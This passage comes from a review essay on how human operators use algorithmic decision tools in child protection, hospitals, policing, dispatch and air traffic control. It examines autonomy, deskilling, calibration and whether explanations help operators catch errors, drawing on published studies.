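The designers chose the longer period deliberately. Screeners already concentrate on the immediate allegation, so a score for long-term risk could add something they would otherwise miss. That argument is reasonable, but the workers who accepted it were unsure how to combine the two kinds of risk, and others thought long-term risk should play no part in their decision. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the mismatch also undermines simple comparisons of accuracy between screeners and the model, since they predict different things.

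One screener also argued that investigating a family makes it more likely that the children will be removed, because only the agency can remove them. Parents in a custody dispute can raise a score by repeatedly reporting each other. Screeners often knew things about a family that the model's data lacked or got wrong, for example that a father who counted towards the score was in jail and had no contact with the child. This knowledge may explain how staff caught many of the faulty scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

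Workers may not accurately report how much they rely on the score. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but then, while a researcher watched, switched from closing a referral to investigating it because the score was high.

Police officers have faced a similar mismatch. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), seven law enforcement agents in Milwaukee tried a map of hotspots for robbery, larceny and vehicle theft. The agents paid more attention to district boundaries and to how crimes related to each other. The evidence is thin because the study involved only seven people and an experimental map. Still, an explanation of how the software drew its hotspots would not have helped the agents determine whether two robberies were connected.

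### Doctors who did not need the model's reasoning

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed American hospital. The hospital used a machine-learning system called TREWS to warn of sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that makes organs fail and can kill. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Unlike the screeners, they did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision. They came to trust the system by watching it work, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how researchers had validated it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own.

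These clinicians could check an alert by examining the patient. After they gave feedback, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. This gave less early warning, but it meant doctors had something to verify. In later data from five hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 percent of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they assessed. They kept responding even though most of the alerts they assessed were false alarms. A false alarm here means checking the patient and the chart, but in child protection it can send an investigator to a family's door.

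The study covers one hospital, where staff could question the people deploying the system and adjust the alerts' sensitivity. TREWS had also replaced an alert that staff found irritating, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

Clinicians at another health system wanted more explanation. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) describes their views on a sepsis alert that their employer had yet to build. They asked how developers would make the model and which factors went into its predictions. People may lose interest in explanations once they have used a system, but Allegheny's screeners had years of experience and were still asking. This may be because screeners seldom learn whether a score was right, while clinicians soon find out whether an alert was.

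In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, but they didn't have to give up speed or accuracy for it, so the survey doesn't show how strongly they want it. Only 22 had ever used AI in clinical practice. Three-quarters would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, but only 44 percent would trust it about a critically ill patient in intensive care.

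Eleven clinicians also gave interviews and compared mock alerts. Ten preferred an opt-in alert, which let them review a suggestion before accepting it, and one nurse practitioner said users should be able to override a supportive tool. Most of the police studies contain no request this direct. Seven clinicians preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the evidence over a short recommendation. But the paired alerts differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature the clinicians liked.

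For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI experts and eight Dutch clinicians who plan treatment, including oncologists and a cardiologist. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had included in a model's training data and which they had left out, so that they could judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them. They also wanted specific warnings and clinically meaningful measures of performance.

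Developers designed one breast-cancer tool to estimate the risk of recurrence after curative treatment, but others used it to choose initial treatment and got inadequate recommendations. A clear statement of which patients the tool was for might have revealed the error, even if a list of the factors behind each estimate did not.

### Dispatchers and air traffic controllers

At the critical care desk of the Welsh ambulance control centre, two people monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to around 15. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) spent more than 50 hours getting to know this work and another 22 recording it in detail, to find out where AI might help. The staff first read a single line of text about each call and decide which calls to open. They then choose which of those to pursue by listening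 in or contacting the scene, and finally decide whether to send a team.

The staff wanted help with opening calls and very little with the rest. They thought that if software suggested sending a team, human oversight would be meaningful only if they had reviewed the call themselves. They often act on information that isn't in any database, such as which team has had trouble with its equipment that day. They also expected an algorithm to be long-winded and awkward to question, whereas a colleague can justify a judgement in a few words and answer a follow-up question. Current language models can give short answers, so the concern about length may be out of date, but those answers won't help if the model lacks the facts.

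Air traffic controllers wanted to see what the software was basing its decisions on and what it would do next. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed them two programs directing simulated traffic and marked the aircraft that influenced each decision on the display. The controllers noticed that one program was giving weight to an aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they considered negligible. The other program also displayed its complete plans, which they found useful but a lot to take in. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers do not report how many controllers took part.

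The controllers often judged the programs' work to be below professional standards and trusted them less as a result. Employers that add transparency to win staff over should expect the same if the system is mediocre, because seeing clearly how it works ought to make people trust it less.

### Why "transparency" means different things

Differences between the jobs help explain these requests. The entries for police are broad because patrol and desk work have little in common.

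| Operator | Time for a decision | Learns the outcome? | Who can check later | Fit between target and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer or analyst | Seconds at a roadside, days at a desk | Sometimes, through an arrest or trial | Supervisors and courts | Partial for crime maps, which omit links between crimes |
| Child-protection screener | Minutes | Rarely | Supervisors, the analytics team and the investigating caseworker | Poor: removal within two years against danger now |
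| Hospital clinician with a sepsis alert | Minutes to hours | Usually, as the illness develops | Colleagues treating the same patient | Close: both concern sepsis in this patient |
| Emergency dispatcher | Seconds to minutes | Only in part | Auditors with call recordings | No system yet, and a poor record of who would have benefited |

Workers can use only as much explanation as they have time to read. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in 90 minutes, about one every six minutes. Six minutes is enough to read three factors but not to study a detailed chart. Clinicians using TREWS also had little time to explore its display of which measurements mattered most. The Dutch specialists' questions about training data are easier to answer before a clinic opens than during a consultation.

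Operators can judge a system by its record only if they see outcomes. Otherwise they have to judge it by its reasoning, which is probably why the screeners cared so much about the factors. The Welsh dispatchers learn about some outcomes because they also work shifts in the field and discuss surprising cases, but the service's data are a poor guide to whether a dispatch was right. If a patient dies before the team can treat them, the record shows no intervention, just as it does when the team was never needed. Patients who should have had a team but did not get one are even harder to find. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians review a small sample of the software's suggestions each shift.

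What an explanation has to do depends partly on who will examine the decision later. A police officer may need reasons that will stand up in court. Some screeners wanted help justifying a decision to the caseworker who had to visit the family and could not see the score. If the tool predicts something other than what the worker is trying to judge, the worker also needs to know what the score predicts before a list of factors can be of much use.

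No study has varied these four conditions to test their effects, and Colorado does not fit the theory well. Screeners there had no explanations either, yet Grimon and Mills found no sign of aversion to the tool in what workers told them. Team discussions shifted towards matters the score did not cover, as one would hope. This does not prove the workers were satisfied, but they were free to ignore the score, whereas Allegheny's staff had mandatory investigations and monthly reviews of their overrides. The Allegheny screener who asked for the top three factors said they would make the tool feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do". Workers there who asked for transparency may partly have wanted more say in the decision.

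## Autonomy: how much room for judgement the operator keeps

Allegheny's screeners were allowed to overrule the tool, yet some followed high scores they disagreed with. The authority to decide, which comes from a law or an employer, is only one part of autonomy. Operators also need the practical freedom to use that authority, which depends on time, supervisors and what happens to people who disagree, and the skill to reach a judgement without the system.

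An operator can lose authority, freedom or skill while keeping the other two. The Boston housing staff whom Lipsky described lost the authority to steer applicants under a new rule, but they still had the means and knowledge to do it, and they carried on. A police officer who has to justify every departure from a crime map, and never has to justify following it, has authority and skill but little freedom. A doctor who has come to rely on software to spot growths in the bowel may be free to look wherever they like but notice less.

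*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a framework for human oversight. To intervene, a person must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. A person without that control may still be responsible.

People can also feel autonomous without having much influence. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work mostly autonomous, in that they controlled how and when they did it. But they doubted, with reason, that their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the feedback changed the assistant only once. A redesigned screen made the work more stimulating but did not remove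 the doubt. Operators could therefore score well on a questionnaire about autonomy even when they change almost nothing.

### Which part of the job the machine does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For choosing what to do, the paper uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At levels 7 to 9 the machine acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much the person finds out. At level 10 it acts by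 itself and ignores the person.

Most decision support is at levels 2 to 4. Allegheny's default for its highest-scoring referrals is closer to level 6, since an investigation follows unless staff object.

The division into functions is more useful than the numbered levels, because a system can leave the final choice to the operator and still determine much of it earlier. With LATIS, the crime-linkage tool, the analyst decides freely which crimes to link, but the tool has already narrowed the options to its top 20, as at level 3. If the list draws on all 37,000 cases in the database, it includes about one in 1,850.

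The list may leave out crime number 21 only because somebody chose to stop at 20, even if its estimated probability is almost the same as number 20's. An analyst who can scroll further, or search the database by their own criteria, regains some freedom of choice if they have the time. The ten levels describe how much the machine does, so they do not capture how much of this freedom the operator can recover.

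More automation does not always leave the operator less room for judgement. No analyst can read 37,000 files, so an analyst searching without the list would also leave most of them unread. The list may well include crimes that the analyst would never have found. It limits autonomy mainly when it replaces the analyst's own search instead of adding to it.

### Whether feeling free improves the work

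In an experiment reported in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), 274 people oversaw simulated drones through ten critical situations. An AI system offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. People offered only one action performed better, as expected, because the AI made no mistakes and had removed the wrong answers. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew as the experiment went on.

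Among the people who had several options, those who felt more autonomous performed better. Supporters of operator autonomy are likely to quote this result, but the experiment varied how many options people had, not how autonomous they felt, and people may have felt more in control because they were doing well. The result is therefore weaker evidence that increasing the feeling of autonomy would improve decisions, and does not establish it, although the experiment does give good evidence that restricting choices reduces the feeling.

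Assuming that the AI is perfect is a bigger limitation. If the system is wrong and permits only one action, the operator cannot correct it, though having more options doesn't guarantee a correction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment on predicting medical emergencies in which people's performance collapsed when the algorithm was badly wrong, even when the data displayed with its prediction did not support that prediction.

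Restricting options may also defeat one purpose of having a person there. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) point out that employers use human overseers partly so that somebody is genuinely responsible when things go wrong. It is hard to hold an operator responsible in that sense if the software blocked the right action. An employer with a very accurate system might accept this to reduce errors, but should not then describe the operator as the one who decides.

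### A cage in Berlin and a colleague in Amsterdam

The Berlin and Amsterdam police gave their staff very different amounts of freedom with much the same technology. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) interviewed people at several levels of both forces and read policy documents. They chose the two forces because they were dissimilar organisations with comparable systems. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises their findings in French.

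Berlin's KrimPro system forecast burglaries. It divided the city into 4,500 areas of 400 by 400 metres and gave each a risk score every day. An area rated high-risk kept that label for three days. A staff unit sent the results to local stations as colour-coded PDF maps. Staff at the stations had received no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, but they felt strong pressure to follow its advice, and management monitored whether they did.

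Amsterdam's police used the Crime Anticipation System, which marked areas of raised risk on a map in yellow, orange or red. Intelligence specialists could choose which types of crime to display. They combined the map with what they already knew to write weekly advisory reports and prepare daily briefings. The force had a policy on how to use the system and expected people to use it, but did not enforce compliance. Most interviewees thought the system could help them, although a minority of the specialists saw no added value.

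Meijer and his co-authors call the Berlin arrangement an algorithmic cage, because the system strengthened controls that managers already had over their staff, and the Amsterdam one an algorithmic colleague, because it supported professional judgement. They conclude that an algorithm does not impose a particular way of organising work. That seems right, and it means a buyer cannot tell from a product demonstration how much autonomy the staff will have.

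Most of the Amsterdam force never saw the system. Patrol officers received briefings from the specialists, and an officer who disagreed with a briefing may not have known that it was based on a forecast. Amsterdam kept more room for judgement than Berlin did, but much of it belonged to the specialists. In Berlin the map went straight to the stations, and nobody had the job of questioning it first. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021), a separate study of KrimPro, describes a form of government organisation that automates professional work, whereas earlier uses of computers had improved routine administration.

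The comparison covers only two forces and does not show which arrangement prevented more burglaries. The forecasts may have had little effect under either one. Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Effectiveness*, interviewed representatives of three German state police forces, including Berlin's, who did not claim that their predictive programs directly reduced crime. That makes the pressure on Berlin's officers harder to justify, since a force that doubts a forecast's effect has little reason to insist that officers follow it.

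Pressure to accept AI advice can come from incentives as well as from supervisors. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that performance targets and rewards can make it sensible for workers to accept AI advice without much thought. If checking takes effort and brings no reward, people will check less. When the researchers changed the incentives in an experiment, participants relied less on wrong advice and performed better together with the AI. An employer could therefore give workers more freedom in practice by changing their incentives, without changing the software or the formal rules.

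### The argument for leaving discretion

The usual argument for discretion is that decisions will be better if operators can depart from the model's advice, because models miss local facts that matter to a case, and operators know those facts and use them to depart in the right cases. Many defenders of discretion establish that models miss such facts but assume the rest.

Models miss relevant facts. The Colorado model could not read the allegation that had prompted the call, and an Allegheny score could count a father who was in jail. Better data would fix some of these gaps. A link to jail records would have corrected the Allegheny score, and current language models can read the notes of a call. The case for operator discretion will weaken wherever the inputs improve, but it will not disappear, because some facts are too recent or too informal for any database, such as which ambulance team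 has had trouble with its equipment that day. Somebody also has to foresee that a fact will matter before adding it to a model. And linking more records means collecting more information about families, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Only some operators know the missing facts. An officer who has worked the same streets for ten years may know that the burglaries stopped when one man moved away. An officer sent across the city for a single shift won't know that, and a child-protection screener knows little beyond the files and what the caller says. People can also be confident and wrong, like the screeners who misjudged what raised a family's score. The best reply is to give discretion to the people in a position to know something. Amsterdam did roughly that by giving its map to specialists, though patrol officers then need a way to tell the specialists what they know.

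The claim that operators depart from the model in the right cases is the hardest to defend, because discretion also lets in bias and inconsistency. One officer may ignore a marked square because the school there is closed for the holidays, and another because they prefer to patrol where they expect to find people of a certain kind. The Boston clerks had excellent local knowledge and used it to favour elderly white applicants. Two screeners can treat the same family differently, whereas a model at least gives the same score to the same inputs. The day of the week may matter too, since Pokharel found that overrides peaked on Mondays in one set of caseworker data.

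Defenders of discretion can answer that a consistent system can still be unfair. A model that learns from biased police records will reproduce that bias at every station. If officers make different errors, some of them will cancel out, though prejudices that officers share will not. Taking discretion from operators also gives more of it to the people who choose what the model predicts, where to set the threshold and which data to use. Their choices affect every case, and the public rarely sees them being made.

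Supervisors can also check how operators use their discretion, for example by asking for reasons and comparing decisions across staff. This is probably the most useful response, as long as supervisors review a sample of all decisions, including those where the operator agreed with the system, so that disagreeing does not bring extra scrutiny.

These replies show that bias would remain even if operators had no discretion, but they don't establish that operators improve decisions when they override the system. Only comparing overrides with outcomes can show whether they do. Until that comparison has been made for a given workplace, the argument supports leaving operators there some discretion but is little help in deciding how much.

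### What happens to skill

All of this assumes that operators can still judge a case for themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

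In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

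They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) when working without it afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

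Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Margaret Zhou (2025) considers this omission important in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical review of the study. The patients may have differed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which barely changed the result, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

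In a secondary result, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the software switched on, which is lower than their unaided rate before it arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is puzzling because trials usually find the opposite. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7 percent with such software and 36.7 percent without. The Polish doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas, in which case part of the decline in unaided detection had nothing to do with skill.

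The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the fourteen men. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. To rule out an ordinary drift in performance, the researchers argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. The same reasoning makes rapid deskilling less plausible. They suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without the software, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability. The patient is no better off either way, but attention might return quickly with a reminder, while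 a lost skill would need retraining.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline between January 2021 and December 2023 at a Yokohama hospital that had put detection software in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients in two matched groups of equal size, one examined with the software and one without. In examinations without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them up, and those with low rates stayed about the same. This was one hospital and again not a randomised test of skill, but the study lasted much longer than the Polish one and included more patients.

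The doctors in both studies still did about half of their examinations unaided, so the studies provide little evidence about doctors who use the software for every examination, whose risk of losing skill is presumably greater. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that existing research does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. That is a fair reading, since loss of skill is a reasonable worry but nobody yet knows how often it happens.

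Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced staff. *Ontological deskilling* describes one common account of deskilling, in which people lose opportunities to repeat a task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they have learned. A specialist with 28 years of practice has already had those opportunities. *Deskilling dilemma*, a 2026 commentary, warns of clinicians who perform well when well supported but struggle in ambiguous situations because they never learned to handle them. The colonoscopy results cannot confirm that trainees are at greater risk, since the Polish study included no trainees and the Japanese one excluded examinations by novices.

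Officers in Scotland had the same fear about their own work. But policing has no obvious equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, a widely accepted score that an employer could track before and after introducing a system. A force could ask its planners to choose patrol areas without the map on some days and compare their choices with where crimes were later reported. It would need to start these tests before introducing the map, to have a baseline.

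## Transparency: what the operator must be able to understand

An analyst who can still judge a case unaided has to decide how much weight to give the system's estimate. Suppose the crime-linkage tool LATIS puts the chance that two assaults are linked at 0.8. The analyst may want to know what data the estimate rests on, why this pair scored so high, how uncertain the estimate is, where the system tends to perform badly, and how often it has been wrong. People call all of these transparency, but a system can provide one without the others. The hospital staff who trusted the TREWS sepsis alert, for example, knew something about its record but very little about how it produced its alerts.

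### Five things to know about a score

Knowing what data a system uses helps an operator see what the system has missed or got wrong. The Allegheny screener knew that a child's father was in jail, but could discount the score only after realising that the model had included him in its calculation.

Simple models are the easiest to explain. Crime linkage has traditionally used logistic regression, and *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) lists simplicity and interpretability as the method's advantages. The model multiplies each feature, such as the distance between two crimes, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights can work out exactly how much the distance contributed. More complex models often need a second program to estimate each feature's contribution, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that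 this program only approximates what the model did.

Sometimes the score itself expresses confidence, as with a linkage probability of 0.8. A map that only colours a square red doesn't show how confident the system is, so the officer cannot tell a near-certain prediction from a marginal one.

An operator who knows a system's general limits and past errors can apply that knowledge to a single case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but goes wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Knowing which kind of error the system tends to make also helps. If it rarely raises false alarms but often misses things, the operator can accept its alarms and spend the time saved checking cases it passed as safe.

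### The operator, the court and the public

Operators need information before they act, and no more than they have time to read. A court that examines the decision months later can spend days on it, and may need to establish what the system did, which data it used, and whether someone else could reproduce the result.

This affects what counts as a good explanation. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single decision should let the person check the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the system's real reasoning. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can be sound even though it doesn't describe how they reached the conclusion. That standard seems right for an analyst deciding whether to open a file, but it would be a poor one for a court asking why police searched one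 house and not another, because a sound justification could conceal that the system had relied on something it should not have used.

The public is usually interested in the system as a whole. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies for a short non-technical description of each tool and a second tier of technical detail. One commercial interviewee told Zilka and colleagues that this detail could be dangerous for tools that predict whether a crime is solvable, since these use only a few factors. A burglar who knew the factors could be careful about that evidence. But an investigator needs to know the same factors to check whether a case marked as unsolvable has a witness the tool did not take into account. Some interviewees suggested disclosure in tiers, or a non-public version of the standard with independent oversight. Either would let a police force share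 such details with its staff without making them public.

Trade secrets are a different obstacle. The same interviewee said that once a company publishes an algorithm, nothing stops someone else from taking and selling it. That is a reason to withhold code, which few operators could use anyway, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates.

### What a score of 80 percent should mean

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions turn out to be true. Suppose a tool has scored 100 pairs of crimes at 80 percent. If the tool is calibrated, about 80 of the pairs are linked. If 95 are linked, the tool is underconfident. If only 50 are linked, it is overconfident, and an analyst who trusts its scores will pursue far more false links than expected.

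An analyst cannot check the tool's calibration from a handful of cases. Even if the tool is perfectly calibrated, ten pairs of crimes that it scores as 80 percent likely to be linked will include six or fewer true links about one time in eight. An analyst could conclude from six true links that the tool's scores are too high, or from ten that it is never wrong. Someone has to collect results from many analysts over many months, which is impossible if nobody learns whether the crimes were linked.

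A tool can also be calibrated on average but wrong for the case at hand. Suppose 50 of the 100 pairs come from cities and 50 from rural areas, and 45 of the city pairs are linked but only 35 of the rural ones. The total is the expected 80, but the true rate is 90 percent in cities and 70 percent in rural areas. Knowing this would help an analyst reviewing rural pairs more than another chart of contributing features would.

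Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If one pair of crimes in 100 is linked, a program that gives every pair a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which pairs to examine. A tool can also rank the pairs correctly while giving probabilities that are all too high. This doesn't affect an analyst who always examines the top 20 pairs, but it misleads one who examines only pairs that score at least 50 percent.

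Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Calibration also complicates this definition. An analyst who follows up all 100 pairs will be wrong about 20 of them, and by this definition has relied too much on the tool in those 20 cases, even if nothing distinguished them beforehand. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party, human or machine, was more likely to be right. This is fairer to the operator, especially in predictions about people, but it requires a good estimate of how often each is right. Most experiments still use the simpler definition, so some of the "overreliance" they report is reasonable reliance on advice that turned out to be wrong.

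Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people benefit from seeing the probability an AI assigns to its answer. They gave students difficult questions, deliberately chosen so that the AI would get 40 percent of them wrong. On verbal logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw these probabilities got 47 percent of the questions right, no better than students who saw only the AI's answer, who got 48.5 percent right. Choosing questions this way would make almost any model look overconfident, but operators face a similar problem if the cases that reach them are the hard ones.

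On visual puzzles, where a different model spread its probabilities more widely, students who saw those probabilities got 60.5 percent right. The researchers later calculated that students would have scored 69.5 percent under a simple rule of taking the AI's answer when it was well ahead of its second choice and otherwise keeping their own. That figure may be too high because it comes from the same students' answers, but it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that students did not fully use.

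### How crime analysts used their reasons

The analysts who helped design LATIS asked for transparency in their first focus groups. In later workshops they specified that they wanted a ranked list, the features behind each ranking, and a way to compare the crimes' behavioural details for themselves. For that comparison, the developers provided a "behavioural matrix", in which each row is a crime, each of the columns (sometimes more than a hundred) is something an offender might do, and a coloured cell means that the offender did it. Analysts already made such tables by hand. The matrix does not use the AI's predictions, so it gives analysts some evidence against which to test the ranking. The coloured cells in the ranked list, by contrast, only break the model's own estimate into parts.

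Woodhams and colleagues watched six volunteers, three analysts and three senior analysts, use the tool at their secure workplace. Each worked through up to three real crime series they did not already know, in sessions that usually lasted 75 to 120 minutes. Two people missed the third series, which left 16 sessions. Two researchers took notes to supplement the eye-tracking and the log of clicks on the matrix.

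The analysts looked most at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find its file in other databases. They looked next most at the distance between the crimes and the similarity of method, which got nearly equal attention. The other three features, the gaps in date, time of day and victim's age, got less. Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool shows analysts what matters to their decisions, since distance and method also contributed most to the model's scores. That may be true, but analysts also know these two features best and might have looked at them out of habit, and eye-tracking cannot show whether a coloured cell changed anyone's mind.

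One analyst praised the coloured cells for drawing attention to key information. There was also a request to remove features from the list when they seemed irrelevant to a case. This is sensible, but the tool would also have to recalculate the score. If it only hid the victim's age from the screen, for example, the analyst would see a probability that still depended on a feature they had rejected.

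The clicks are better evidence that analysts checked the ranking. Analysts opened the matrix 279 times, and 260 of those times they compared the index offence with just one other crime. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times. This fits the researchers' conclusion that analysts used the ranking to find candidates, which they then checked against behaviour.

But the average hides large differences between analysts. One opened the matrix 38 times in the first session and kept it open for more than two hours in total. Another opened it once in each of the last two sessions, for 19 seconds and 11 seconds. That analyst may have checked the crimes in other databases, which neither the eye-tracker nor the click log covered, or may have decided that the list was good enough. The time analysts spent on the matrix also fell by about a third after the first session. The first offence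 was the most complicated and the analysts were getting used to the tool, so they may simply have needed less time, but they may also have been checking less carefully.

A more serious limit is that the study gives no evidence that the explanations or the matrix led analysts to better decisions, though it gives good evidence that analysts used them. It does not report whether analysts picked out the linked crimes. Every list contained a truly linked crime, although neither the analysts nor the researchers running the sessions knew this, so no analyst had to recognise that none of the candidates was linked. In ordinary work an offender may have no other crime in the database, and the list will still have 20 entries with coloured cells.

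### Retired officers and invented hotspots

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did measure decisions. They recruited 180 members of the public and 12 retired Dutch police officers, because serving officers were hesitant to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose one of several possible hotspots to send a patrol to, saw the AI's choice, and made a final decision.

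One group got no explanation of the AI's choice. The others got one in text, in pictures, or in both. The explanations gave the factors behind the choice with a percentage for each, a confidence score, what remained uncertain, and a similar past case. They covered most of what an operator might ask for, but not the system's record of errors.

Officers who got text and pictures together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But there were only 12 officers across four conditions, about three in each, so the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in each group. Among the 180 members of the public, 45 to a condition, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust, though they found pictures, alone or with text, more useful than no explanation.

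No explanation improved what the researchers call appropriate trust, which they measured in several ways, including whether people followed correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. On average, the officers chose the correct hotspot in four rounds out of eight and the public in three. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the AI's recommendation. Twelve members of the public said they simply accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, so a longer explanation could have made matters worse for them.

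The null result is less damning than it looks, because the researchers decided in advance which hotspots would count as correct. They had little choice, since nobody can prove where a patrol should have gone. But under their plan, the AI was right in two of the four rounds in which they had classed it as highly trustworthy, and in two of the four in which they had not. Knowing how good the system's data were therefore could not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The notes were a better guide, because they pointed to the correct hotspot in all four rounds in which the participant supposedly knew the area well. Someone who followed the notes every time would have scored five out of eight, more than either group averaged. The experiment shows that a detailed explanation can fail to improve decisions, and perhaps that it can distract people from better evidence. It provides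 little evidence about explanations of errors that an officer could detect.

### Whether explanations expose errors

The usual argument for explanations is that they help operators rely on a system appropriately. An operator who sees the reasons for an output can compare them with what they know, reject the output if the reasons are bad, and accept it otherwise. This fails when a bad output comes with reasons the operator can't recognise as bad, which happens often.

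Fok and Weld illustrate this with a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It labels one review positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The explanation looks fine because those words are favourable, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words will accept the mistake with more confidence than before. A system can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a careful operator may reject a correct answer. Even an operator who avoids these errors has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

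Fok and Weld also listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and asked whether people and AI together had done better than either alone. In 24 of the tests, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and the combination did better in only three. In those three, people given just the AI's prediction and a confidence score also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other five tests, people could check the answer, and the combination did better in all five. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, so they may have been readier to call an explanation checkable if it had worked.

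Newer experiments mostly support their doubts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. With explanations, people accepted correct advice 74.6 percent of the time, up from 69.9 percent. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time, down from 40.0 percent, but that drop could be due to chance. Because people made more correct decisions overall with explanations, a buyer of such a system might conclude that the explanations had helped people think.

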